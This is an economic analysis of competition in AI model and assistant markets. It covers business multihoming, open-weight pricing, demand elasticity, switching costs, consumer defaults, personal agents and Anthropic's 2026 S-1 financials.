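Businesses also use more capable models for some tasks than for others. In late 2025, the models that OpenRouter's customers used for programming averaged 0.51 on the Intelligence Index, against 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Even programmers, the most demanding group, mostly used models less capable than the best available, which scored above 0.7. Models scoring about 0.6 or less produced 90 per cent of tokens.

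Prices varied more across uses than model ability did. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million tokens read for search engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank higher in search results), 17 cents for translation and 16 cents for legal work. Demirer and colleagues interpret these differences as differences in willingness to pay for better models. The legal figure casts some doubt on that interpretation, because mistakes in legal work can be expensive and legal users adopted new models quickly. Legal work is a small category, so a few large applications may dominate it.

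Use is much more concentrated within each category than on the site as a whole. Programming, health and marketing each have an HHI between 3,000 and 5,000. Translation's is close to 8,000, about the same as if two developers had 89 and 11 per cent of use. A business that needs one kind of work may therefore have fewer serious candidates than the total number of developers suggests. Translation is probably an exception, despite its high HHI. Weak models do it well enough, so a customer who disliked the leading model could choose from hundreds of others.

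As prices fell, customers moved to better models and kept paying about the same per token. The price of a model as good as GPT-4 dropped about a thousandfold in two years, but the average price per token on OpenRouter hardly changed during 2025. Over the same year, the median ability of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44. This demand for better models gives developers a reason to keep improving them.

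### Using several models at once

On Azure, the share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to about 50 per cent in mid-2025. Most of these firms still put over 90 per cent of their usage on one model, though a substantial minority gave a second model at least 15 per cent. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most use of multiple models is experimentation.

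The Azure figures count models, but competition policy is concerned with suppliers. A firm that used both GPT-4 and GPT-4o counts as multihoming even though it used only OpenAI's models, while a firm that used GPT-4o on Azure and Claude through Amazon counts as using only one model. The figures can therefore overstate or understate how many firms use more than one supplier.

Fradkin found much more mixing of models, but at the level of whole apps. Users of the programming tools Cline and Roo Code relied on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models in the same week. This doesn't contradict the Azure result, because an app combines the choices of thousands of people, each of whom may use only one model.

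Surveys give even higher figures. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) asked business leaders in May 2025 about the AI tools in their organisations. Of the 281 who answered the question, 80 per cent reported tools built on more than one model, and 38 per cent reported four or more. However, the respondents came from the mailing list of a Harvard institute for digital business, and only 0.5 per cent of those invited took part. Some of the researchers have also advised Microsoft and other technology firms on competition cases. An organisation would count as multihoming if one department had Microsoft Copilot and another paid for Claude, even if no employee ever compared the two.

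Payment records can show whether firms buy from more than one supplier. Ramp is a US company that issues corporate cards and pays invoices for more than 70,000 businesses. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, found in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16 per cent of these businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, twice as many as a year before. Kharazian saw two possible explanations. Different teams may prefer different tools, in which case the overlap will last, or firms may be trying out a second supplier before settling on one.

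More recent figures support the idea that the overlap will last. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 44.8 per cent of businesses paid Anthropic in October 2026 and 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI, while 56.8 per cent paid for any AI. The first two shares add up to 85.4 per cent, which is 28.6 points more than the third, so at least 28.6 per cent of businesses, or about half of those that paid for AI, must have paid both companies.

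| Evidence | What counts as multihoming | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues, mid-2025 | More than one model on Azure in a month | About 50% of Azure's model customers |
| Asoni and colleagues, May 2025 | Tools built on more than one model | 80% of respondents' organisations |
| Kharazian | Paying both OpenAI and Anthropic | 16% of all businesses on Ramp |
| Calculated from Kharazian, October 2026 | Paying both OpenAI and Anthropic | At least 29% of all businesses on Ramp |

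The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* notes that these adoption figures count how many businesses pay a supplier, not how much they pay, and that the businesses are mostly American. Both companies' shares also jumped by seven or eight points between April and June 2026, far more than in a normal month, so Ramp may have changed how it counts. The October calculation doesn't depend on that. It means many businesses already have an account with a second supplier, which makes their threat to move work there more credible, even if they rarely do.

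### Why cheap models earn so little

Open-weight models are the hardest case to explain if businesses shop around. They cost 87 per cent less than closed models with the same Intelligence Index score (Demirer and colleagues round this to 90), yet their share of tokens was about 25 per cent in both January and December 2025. It rose to 45 per cent in August, so it varied more than the paper's headline figure of "below 30%" implies.

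If open models cost a tenth as much per token as closed ones, a 30 per cent share of tokens makes up only about 4 per cent of spending, and even a 45 per cent share makes up less than 8 per cent. Menlo Ventures' 2026 figures, which cover businesses in general, are a useful check. Open models had 19 per cent of usage, up from 11 per cent a year earlier, but only 4 per cent of spending. These shares imply that a token from an open model cost about 18 per cent as much as one from a closed model. Menlo invests in Anthropic and benefits if customers are seen to prefer closed models, but on this point its figures are consistent with the academic ones.

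A business might turn down an 87 per cent discount because it cares about privacy, customer support, reputation, or quality that benchmarks miss. The discount may also be small in money. Suppose a task costs $1 with a closed model and 10 cents with an open one. If the open model fails on one more task in twenty, and each failure takes $20 of an employee's time to fix, the extra failures cost an average of $1 per task, which is more than the 90 cents saved.

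A customer's experience of a model also depends on the company that runs it. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, measured open-weight models on 29 Chinese and other hosting services in late 2025. The same model could differ between hosts in speed, in the length of text it accepted and in how it reported errors. A customer who has a bad experience may blame the model when the host is at fault.

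Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so their adoption in the United States is also a test of whether American firms can keep their customers. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* estimates this adoption from payments to platforms that serve many models. In June 2026, 5.8 per cent of businesses that bought AI used such a platform, up from 4.5 per cent in January. Of the businesses that did, 96.4 per cent also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, so only about 0.2 per cent of AI buyers used a platform without paying either company.

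The median firm using these platforms spent $248 per employee on AI in June, 23 times as much as the median AI buyer. Ramp concludes that cheap models let heavy users do more, rather than replace the expensive ones. Platform use is a rough measure of adoption, because the platforms also carry closed models, and because it misses firms that run a Chinese model on their own servers or whose software supplier has chosen one without publicising it. By autumn there were signs of faster growth. *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (Kharazian, 2026) lists DeepSeek twice among the fastest-growing software suppliers, although ranking by growth rate favours firms that start small.

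### What a price cut does to spending

The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. With an elasticity of ε, halving the price multiplies the quantity by 2^ε and spending by 2^(ε−1). If ε is 1.1, customers buy 2.14 times as many tokens and spend 7 per cent more. If ε is below 1, they spend less, and the market can support fewer developers unless developers' costs also fall.

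Demirer and colleagues estimated the price elasticity of demand by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model on the same day. A simple comparison of all models gave an elasticity of only 0.55, which is misleading because better models both cost more and sell more. Comparing hosts of the same model raised the estimate to 1.08, and allowing for lasting differences between hosts raised it to 1.11. The standard error is 0.22, so values from about 0.7 to 1.5 are plausible. Halving the price would cut spending by about 20 per cent at the low end of that range and raise it by about 45 per cent at the high end.

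Even a precise estimate of this kind would not measure demand for AI as a whole, because a host that cuts its price can take sales from other hosts. Imagine two hosts that each sell 100 million tokens of the same model at $1 per million. One halves its price and its sales rise to 214 million tokens, so its revenue grows from $100 to $107, which implies an elasticity above one. If 90 million of those tokens came from the other host, total use of the model has grown by only 12 per cent, and total spending on it has fallen from $200 to $117.

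The estimate also covers only open-weight models. OpenRouter's software automatically sends many requests to cheaper hosts, so customers' decisions don't account for all of the response to price. Demirer and colleagues take demand for the whole market to be less elastic than demand for one host. They conclude that price cuts don't raise total spending in the short run but might over several years, as firms find new uses.

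An elasticity of 1.11 is surprisingly low for identical models. It means that a host that charges 10 per cent less would gain only 12 per cent more business. Under the usual formula for a profit-maximising price, a host facing that elasticity should charge about ten times its cost, which is hard to believe when it has 20 competitors. Customers probably take longer than a day to respond to prices, and the long-run elasticity is probably much higher. But if many customers don't switch even between hosts of the same model, slow switching between different models is less surprising.

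In Ramp's data for October 2026, a rough guide to the whole market, the average price per million tokens fell by 21 per cent in a month and spending on AI rose by 1.65 per cent. If both figures cover the same purchases, businesses used about 29 per cent more tokens, which suggests a price elasticity just above one. The true response to price was probably smaller, since use was already growing for other reasons. Part of the fall in the average price may also have come from customers choosing cheaper models.

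### What ties a business to a supplier

Replacing a model is easy in principle. Many suppliers accept requests in the same format, so a developer may need to change only a line or two of code. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* calls the cost of switching between the two companies' coding models "minimal". Routers, which choose a model or host for each request, can switch automatically. Li and colleagues calculate that routing would have cut the cost of one Qwen model by 38 per cent compared with buying from its developer, but they work for a company that sells routing and did not check whether all hosts gave equally good answers. They also found that hosts that claimed to use a common format could return wrong error codes or reject some settings, which engineers must spend time tracking down.

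Most of the effort of switching models goes into redoing the work around them. A business writes instructions to suit a particular model, tests the results and sets spending limits, and has to repeat much of this for a new one. That may be why customers in Li and colleagues' data kept using old versions of Qwen and DeepSeek after better ones appeared, though data from a single point in time can't prove it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet likewise kept many users after Anthropic released Claude 4 Sonnet at the same price. If businesses hesitate to move to a better model from their own supplier, they will hesitate more to switch suppliers.

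Agents could make these ties stronger. An agent needs access to files, programs and company accounts, and its success depends on how well the model works with the software that controls it. According to Menlo Ventures, business spending on frontier AI firms' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while the rest of the coding market grew to $10 billion. This raised the frontier firms' share of spending on coding tools from about 22 per cent to 71 per cent. Programmers who use Cline or Roo Code can pick another model from a menu, but those who use a frontier firm's own agent usually have to learn a new tool to switch to another firm's model.

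Security approval and cloud contracts favour a business's existing suppliers. In the survey by Asoni and colleagues, 40 per cent of those who named barriers to wider use mentioned data privacy and security. Fewer than half of organisations used more than one cloud, compared with the 80 per cent that used several models. A company that keeps its data on Azure can often try a model there without approving a new supplier, and if it has promised Microsoft a minimum yearly payment, its spending on the model may count towards that minimum. This protects a developer only while its rivals' models are unavailable on that cloud. Google offered Gemini only through its own services, but Azure, which had long offered OpenAI's models, began to sell Anthropic's at the end of 2025.

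The value of switching also depends on how long the new supplier's advantage lasts. If switching costs S, the new supplier saves the business D a month, and the old one will match the offer after T months, switching pays only if D × T is greater than S. In October 2026 the median business on Ramp spent $16.32 per employee on AI, or about $1,600 a month for a firm of 100 people. A supplier that was 60 per cent cheaper for four months would save that firm less than $4,000, and a few days of testing could cost that much. In the top 1 per cent, the median was $10,200 per employee. A firm of 100 people spending at that rate would save about $2.4 million from the same discount over the same four months.

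This helps to explain how customers can stay loyal even though the lead changes often. When the lead changes every few months, T is short, and a customer with a modest bill does better to wait for its own supplier to catch up. The heaviest users gain most from testing alternatives, and they also provide most of the leaders' revenue in Ramp's data. According to Kharazian, 1 per cent of businesses account for 80 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from the businesses in that data.

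### The backlash against AI bills in 2026

Those customers began to complain in 2026. Uber's chief technology officer said in the spring that the company had already used up its AI budget for the year. Anthropic had just overtaken OpenAI in Ramp's adoption figures, despite outages and limits on use. Ramp warned that Anthropic would lose business if firms started to send simple tasks to cheaper models. In August, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) covered a report that Anthropic's most powerful model was losing business in this way.

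During 2025, developers of closed models hardly ever changed a price after release. When Ramp analysed the June data, it took the absence of broad price cuts as a sign that the leading American developers were not losing much business. At the end of July, however, OpenAI cut the prices of two models by up to 80 per cent, within days of the Chinese developer Moonshot's release of its open-weight Kimi K3, according to 许's *AI交易裂缝扩大*, an article on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. The timing doesn't prove that the release caused the cuts, but we would expect such cuts if open-weight models were a real threat. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports from Ramp's data that by September firms were paying 41 per cent less per token than in March.

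In *The AI boom has a new complication*, Phillips (2026) saw falling token prices as a reason to question the strength of demand. A month later, in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) found that the cost of renting AI chips had risen. This suggests that AI use was high and that competition or better efficiency was pushing token prices down. Goldman Sachs estimates cited by 许 suggest a change in what customers were buying. Total token use grew about 18-fold in the nine months or so to September, but use of high-margin frontier models grew only half as fast.

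The leading developers still received most of the spending. Frontier models accounted for 69.5 per cent of spending in Ramp's October data, slightly more than in September, although spending by engineering teams was below its summer peak. A customer can also cut its bill by switching to a smaller model from the same developer, in which case the developer earns less but keeps the customer.

Business spending on metered access became more concentrated between 2025 and 2026. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic's share rose from 40 to 55 per cent and OpenAI's from 27 to 31, while Google's fell from 21 to 9. These three shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of 2,770 for 2025 and 4,067 for 2026, and the remaining firms are too small to change the result much. The 2026 figure is about twice Du's estimate of the HHI for model inference in the same year. Menlo has a stake in Anthropic,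 so the exact shares warrant some caution.

Business customers thus had enough bargaining power to bring prices down, but they did not spread their spending over more suppliers. SpaceXAI, which now sells xAI's Grok models, gained more than any other challenger in October, when the share of businesses paying it rose from 4.1 to 6.3 per cent. Kharazian expects it to turn the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic into a three-way race. Kharazian credits its coding product and a popular agent, but also an "immense compute advantage", which few other entrants could match.

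## How consumers choose assistants and personal agents

Unlike businesses, most consumers pay nothing for AI. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, and more than 100 million of them paid, according to OpenAI press briefing figures reported in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. About eleven in twelve users therefore used it for free. Without prices to compare, people may pick an assistant because it came with their phone or out of habit.

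### What the user figures count

OpenAI, which counts weekly users, had 900 million in February 2026. It had more than 1 billion active users at the end of July, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). In *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, Schwartz (2026) quotes Adam Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer products, as saying in the autumn that ChatGPT had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion users in two months.

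Google counts monthly users instead. Its Gemini app had passed 1 billion by October, up from 650 million a year before (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). A person who opens an assistant once a month appears in every monthly count but not in most weekly ones. However, everyone who uses ChatGPT in a given week also uses it in that month, so it has at least 1.2 billion monthly users and leads Gemini on both measures.

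Neither figure measures how much people use an assistant. The research company Comscore, whose data Rijo cites, estimated how Americans divided their prompts among seven assistants. ChatGPT's share fell from 70 per cent in January 2026 to 50 per cent in June, while Gemini's rose from 17 to 30. Comscore did not disclose the size of its panels or any margins of error, so a change of two or three points would mean little, but ChatGPT's 20-point loss is probably real.

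As on OpenRouter, a falling share does not necessarily mean that users left. If the total number of prompts grew by 40 per cent, ChatGPT would have handled as many prompts in June as in January. OpenAI's worldwide user numbers were rising during those months, so much of Gemini's gain may have come from new use.

These shares imply that the HHI for American prompts fell from at least 5,189 to at most 3,800, with the exact figures depending on how the other five assistants divided the rest. Business spending became more concentrated between 2025 and 2026, according to Menlo Ventures' estimates. But it was Google, an established company, that made the consumer market less concentrated, and the two leaders together still had 80 per cent of prompts, down from 87.

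Claude was among the five assistants that shared the remaining 20 per cent, so its consumer share is far smaller than its share of business spending. The latest figure for Meta counts new accounts instead. CNA (October 2026) reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's personal agent, within a month and a half. Some of them may have tried it only once.

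| Assistant | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Over 1.2 billion | Weekly users worldwide, December 2026 | DoNews |
| Gemini | Over 1 billion | Monthly users of the app worldwide, October 2026 | Rijo |
| Muse | Over 10 million | People in the US and Canada who had set up an account by October 2026 | CNA |
| ChatGPT | 50% | US prompts to seven assistants, June 2026 | Comscore, cited by Rijo |
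| Gemini | 30% | The same | Comscore, cited by Rijo |
| Claude and four others | 20% together | The same | Calculated from Comscore |

If assistants and search engines belong to the same market, ChatGPT, the leading assistant, appears to be a distant second to Google. According to Fry, ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google, which would give Google about 83 per cent of the two companies' combined queries. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison. ChatGPT doesn't seem to have reduced the number of Google searches overall. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

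### Why people start with one assistant and stay

Many people had their first conversation with an AI through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. For *Beyond Benchmarks* (March 2026), Awan, Munaf and Noor surveyed users of seven assistants. They recruited respondents in late 2025, mainly through Reddit groups and professional networks.

Of the 170 active users who gave complete data, 82.4 per cent had used at least two assistants in the previous six months and 52.9 per cent at least three. The mean was 2.83 assistants. Awan and colleagues conclude that assistants are interchangeable and that switching costs are negligible.

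The data don't fully support that claim, because the survey recorded which assistants people had used but not how much they used each one. Someone who sends 95% of their prompts to ChatGPT and occasionally tries Gemini and Claude counts as a user of all three. Most businesses that used several models on Azure concentrated their usage in the same way.

The respondents were also unusually keen on AI. Four in five used it daily, and software developers and students made up half the group. Nearly half of the ChatGPT users had a paid plan, about six times the proportion in OpenAI's figures. Less enthusiastic people probably try fewer assistants.

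ChatGPT was also more dominant in this group than the paper's headline percentages suggest. Awan and colleagues report that 158 of 237 respondents, or 67 per cent, used it. But their user counts for the seven assistants add up to 481, which is 2.83 assistants each for 170 people, so the other 67 respondents apparently left the question blank. Among those who answered, about 93 per cent used ChatGPT and 66 per cent used Gemini, and people typically used ChatGPT alongside at least one other assistant.

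Habit may partly explain which assistant people prefer. In one survey, the 100 ChatGPT users who had started with it rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average, while the 39 who had come from another assistant rated it 2.82. Awan and colleagues see this gap as a sign that people judge later products by the first one they knew. Some of the gap could equally reflect taste, which a single survey can't separate from habit. People who chose a rival first may have wanted something that ChatGPT doesn't offer.

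Habit doesn't always stop people from switching assistants, at least among enthusiasts. Fourteen of 45 Claude users had switched to it from another main assistant, 11 of them from ChatGPT. Of 69 paying ChatGPT users surveyed about a 25 per cent price rise, 44 per cent said they would keep their plan, 22 per cent would choose a cheaper one, 20 per cent would go to a competitor and the rest would stop using AI. People often say they will cancel and then don't, so these answers probably overstate how many would leave.

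Stored memory strengthens the habit of using the same assistant. An assistant with memory keeps facts from earlier conversations, such as the user's job, diet or preferred writing style, and applies them later. A rival starts without these facts, so it has to be enough better to make up for weeks of repeated explanations. Unlike the data feedback loop, memory improves the product only for that user, and the developer can benefit from it without training on the data.

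In late 2025 this tie was still weak. Better long-term memory was the second most requested feature in the survey, after image and video generation. Whether the tie strengthens depends on who can use the stored information. Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss argue in *Protocols and Power* (2025) that if authorised AI applications could read a user's data on services such as Gmail, Slack and Facebook, competitors could build products on the same personal context.

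### Defaults and bundles

Defaults influence people before habit or memory does, because they determine which assistant a person tries first. A phone maker can preinstall its own assistant and give it a dedicated button, while a rival has to persuade the owner to download an app. Webster (2026) argues in *Why OpenAI, Amazon and Apple Want to Be the Smartphone* that people's phones determine which AI they use, and OpenAI and Amazon are now developing their own phones.

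Browsers offer the same opportunity. In its search monopoly case against Google, the US Department of Justice cited internal documents showing that the company planned to make Gemini the "primary agent" in Chrome. It also accused Google of a history of making defaults hard to change on Android. Suarez and Berger, in *Agentic AI Future*, add that Judge Mehta seemed sceptical about extending a search case to AI agents.

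Bundling connects the assistant to products that people already use. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) lists 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products, and considers which promote the company's own services or share data with its assistant. Google can connect Gemini to a user's email, calendar, maps and photos. An outside assistant needs permission for each connection, and Google may not allow it.

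But defaults don't guarantee success. ChatGPT became the largest assistant without a phone or office suite of its own, even though Siri was on every iPhone. A default probably helps most when the product is good enough that people don't look for another. Gemini may be an example. The survey's respondents rated it 3.51 and ChatGPT 3.78, a difference that was not statistically significant, and Gemini's share of American prompts rose 13 percentage points in the first half of 2026. Google's newer models may account for some of that growth, however.

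### Whether default use counts as demand

Suppose 100 people buy a phone with assistant A preinstalled. Twenty would seek out A anyway, 20 would install its rival B, and 60 would use whichever was preinstalled. A gets 80 users, but it would get only 20 if the phone maker preinstalled B instead. Sixty of A's 80 users want an assistant but don't particularly want A, so the phone maker decides which one they use.

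All 80 use A, and an advertiser might pay to reach every one of them. But only the 20 count fully as evidence that demand sustains A's position. A's hold over the rest depends on the phone maker, which could switch them to a competitor. When the same company makes both the phone and the assistant, as Google does, its strength in one market supports its position in the other.

Bundles are harder to judge because they change the price as well. If an office subscription includes an assistant for an extra $3 a month and an independent one costs $20, a customer who values the first at $10 and the second at $22 gains $7 from the bundled assistant and $2 from the independent one. Buying the bundle is a real choice at those prices. If the low price comes from shared software and infrastructure, the customer has a good offer. If the office software's profits cover the assistant's losses, the choice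 is better evidence of the office software's strength than of the assistant's.

Changing a default and counting who leaves would show how much use depends on it. The European Union may produce such evidence, because its Digital Markets Act can in some cases require a choice screen for AI agents, according to *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?* The test would need to happen early, since people who started with Gemini because it was the default may prefer it after a year of stored memory.

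### Personal agents

A chatbot answers questions, while a personal agent also acts for its user. Colville notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have released personal agents for consumers since mid-2026. Early users have had agents book restaurants and tennis courts, compare health insurance plans and handle registration with new doctors.

OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September for subscribers on its more expensive plans. On 2 December it opened them to people paying $20 a month (*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, Fortune, December 2026). Dots can browse the web without waiting for an instruction, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Meta's Muse competes for the same role and has an advantage because Meta already runs the social networks and messaging services where many people make their plans.

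A user can switch chatbots by opening another browser tab. Switching agents takes more work. The user has to connect the new agent to email, calendar and payment accounts, set its spending limit, and teach it the preferences the old one had learned. They also have to reassign the old agent's unfinished tasks and cancel its permissions. For a while, they have to check everything the new agent does, because it can make mistakes such as booking a flight for the wrong day.

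For consumers, as for businesses with small bills, the gain from switching may not last long enough to justify the effort. If a new agent saves ten minutes a month more than the old one, and the old one catches up after four months, the user gains 40 minutes. Setting up the new agent could easily take longer.

Agents are also harder to use side by side than chatbots. Two chatbots can answer the same question without harm, but two agents that manage the same calendar can book the same evening twice. A household could use one agent for travel and another for groceries, but each would know less about the household's plans. The survey's average of 2.83 assistants may therefore be a poor guide to how many agents people will use.

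If most households each rely on a single agent, an agent's operator has power over sellers even without a large market share. Ten firms with a tenth of the users each would have an HHI of only 1,000, but a shop would still have to go through a household's agent to reach that household. If 10 million people each spent $200 a month through the same agent, it would handle $24 billion in purchases a year. A 5 per cent commission would come to $1.2 billion, and shops might recover it by raising prices for all customers, including those without agents.

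### How agents choose what to buy

Agents may concentrate sales even if their operators take no commission. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, start from a standard model of choice, in which the value of a product to a buyer is

U = V + ε

V is the part of a product's utility explained by systematic factors such as price and features, and ε covers everything else, such as unobserved tastes and chance. Because ε differs from person to person, a product that is slightly worse on average still finds buyers. If one model chooses for millions of people, those differences between people may shrink.

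Suppose that 40 per cent of shoppers prefer product A, 35 per cent B and 25 per cent C. When they choose for themselves, the HHI is 3,450. An agent that picked the most popular product for everyone would give A the whole market and raise the HHI to 10,000. If an update then made the agent pick B instead, A would lose all its sales even though its price and quality had not changed.

Real agents know something about their users, so the effect should be smaller. But Reusens and colleagues cite experiments by Allouah and colleagues (2025) in which agents concentrated demand on a few products and model updates substantially shifted market shares. They also review research that found language models easier to nudge than people, which gives sellers a reason to design product pages for agents. Different models and detailed user profiles can make choices more varied again. Reusens and colleagues offer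 a theory and a review of earlier work but no new tests, and it is unclear how far these results apply to products like Dots and Muse.

The consulting firm McKinsey forecasts that agents could handle $3 trillion to $5 trillion of commerce worldwide by 2030. This business has barely begun, but even a small fraction of that amount would make a model's unexplained preferences important to manufacturers.

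### Old gatekeepers and new ones

*Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, a report by the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, argues that AI agents are a concern for competition and democracy. According to the report, Google, Meta and Microsoft want to replace dozens of apps and websites with one assistant. They can promote their agents through products that billions of people use, and connect them in ways that newcomers can't match. Once users depend on an agent, its operator could charge sellers high commissions and favour partners or advertisers. It could also use personal data to charge each customer as much as that customer will bear, a practice called surveillance pricing. Control over news and essential services would also give the operator political power.

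The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* raises the same concern about pricing, because users give agents more data and trust than they gave earlier products. Sine (2026), in *Don't Let AI Become the Internet's Gatekeeper*, sees an early form of steering in licensing deals between AI firms and news publishers, some of which help the publishers appear prominently in answers. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells web addresses and websites to small businesses and so benefits when people keep visiting websites.

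Most of this describes what agents could do rather than what they have done. Colville also accepts that the risks are lower if users can easily move to another agent. The argument therefore depends mainly on switching costs, which are hard to measure for products only a few months old.

The opposing view is that agents could weaken today's gatekeepers. A person might compare three insurers and give up, while an agent could compare 20 and fill in the forms for the best one. A lesser-known company with a better offer would then have a chance. KGI's *Agentic Information Future* raises the prospect that agents will disrupt or replace search engines and social media as the places where people find information. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* warns that rules written for current platforms could soon be out of date. A Lawfare article argues that, if the law supports them, agents could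 counterbalance technology companies.

Both sides could be right, because they are partly talking about different markets. An agent can make it easier to switch insurers but harder to switch agents. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) describes agents as a major opportunity to challenge current platforms, but predicts that the first successful ones will serve companies that are platforms or want to become platforms. Different companies might then lead the market without changing its structure. In the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, Sally Hubbard argues that agents should either act for their users or make clear that they act for a company.

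Large sellers also have some power over which agents succeed. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose agent can shop for its user, arguing that Comet put customers' data at risk. An Open Markets Institute newsletter warned that an agent's success might come to depend on connections with large platforms rather than on its quality. If Amazon can choose which agents to admit, an agent that consumers prefer could fail because it can't shop where they do.

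## Whether present usage is a settled business model

More than a billion people use an AI assistant, and over half of the businesses in Ramp's data pay for AI. Even so, this usage may depend on investors' money. Suppose a developer sells $100 worth of AI that costs $60 to run, and spends another $60 on research to keep up with its rivals. Investors cover the $20 loss. If customers would pay $120 for the same service, the firm could end the loss by raising its price. If they would leave instead, investors are paying for part of the usage, and the firm's market share overstates the demand for its product.

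A business model counts as settled here if it meets five conditions:

- Customers pay more than the firm spends on answering their requests.
- The money left over pays for developing the next model.
- Customers stay even when nobody else covers part of their bill.
- Prices hold long enough to recover the cost of a model.
- The payments a firm has promised to make match income it can count on.

Few young companies meet all five, and a firm can fail one for years and survive. But each failure is a sign that something other than customers is keeping the firm in its position.

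### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic had to publish detailed accounts before it could sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) of 26 October covered the first half of the year, and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added the third quarter a week later.

| $ billion, 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
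| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |

The compute figures for the last two quarters come from *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. The first-quarter figure follows from the half-year total of $8.945 billion in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026).

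Anthropic's revenue easily covers the cost of serving its customers. Even if all its compute in the third quarter had gone into answering requests, revenue would have been 1.72 times that cost, and much of the compute went into research. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving customers in the first half at $2.4 billion, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. It also gives $9.7 billion for research computing, but this exceeds the company's whole compute bill for those months, so it probably includes other research costs. If the $2.4 billion is right, the margin on serving customers was about 85 per cent. If all compute is counted as a cost of serving customers, the margin is 45 per cent. The earlier calculation of how many firms a market can support assumed a margin of 60 per cent, which lies between these two estimates.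 Fees to the cloud companies that resell Anthropic's models would lower both estimates.

Paying for the next model is harder. Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter included all research spending and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations, which required no cash that quarter. Without those charges, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so its customers paid for both the service and that quarter's research.

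Anthropic's preferred measure also excludes pay in shares, which is a real cost because it dilutes the other owners. On that measure, its margin fell from 19 per cent to 15 per cent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

Most of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss for the same quarter is an accounting charge. The company had borrowed through notes that convert into its shares. When the shares gain value, it has to record a larger debt to the noteholders, although it pays nothing.

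Cash is a better guide to how much Anthropic has needed its investors. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, with positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Sacra reports operating cash flow of $6.6 billion for the first nine months. Anthropic has so far kept most of its investors' money in reserve, but that reserve still matters because suppliers may sign larger contracts with a company that has so much cash.

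The dispute over fixed costs left open whether Anthropic could cut its research and keep its customers. The company appears to believe it could not. According to Mowshowitz, it tells investors that its core plan is to have AI speed up AI research, and that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company that wants money for research has a reason to argue this, but the third quarter gives it some support. Revenue grew by 47 per cent, after 144 per cent in the quarter before. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a run of Claude models that users disliked while OpenAI's were improving, and also mentions a possible summer lull. A few months of weaker models slowed Anthropic's growth but did not shrink its sales, though a year of them might.

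### Whether Anthropic's customers stay

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 per cent at the end of September. This measure usually compares a group of customers' current spending with their spending a year earlier, so those customers were spending about nine times as much. Total revenue rose about twelvefold over the year. If both figures cover the same period, roughly three quarters of revenue came from customers Anthropic already had a year earlier.

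The word "retention" is misleading, however, because the measure can be high even if many customers leave. Suppose ten customers each spend $1. If five leave and the other five raise their spending to $18 each, the total rises from $10 to $90, and retention is 900 per cent. The figure is strong evidence that some customers greatly expanded their use, but it doesn't show how many stayed.

Some of Anthropic's revenue comes from start-ups that spend their investors' money on AI and sell the result below cost. That revenue would shrink if the investors stopped funding them. Anthropic's accounts don't separate these customers from profitable ones.

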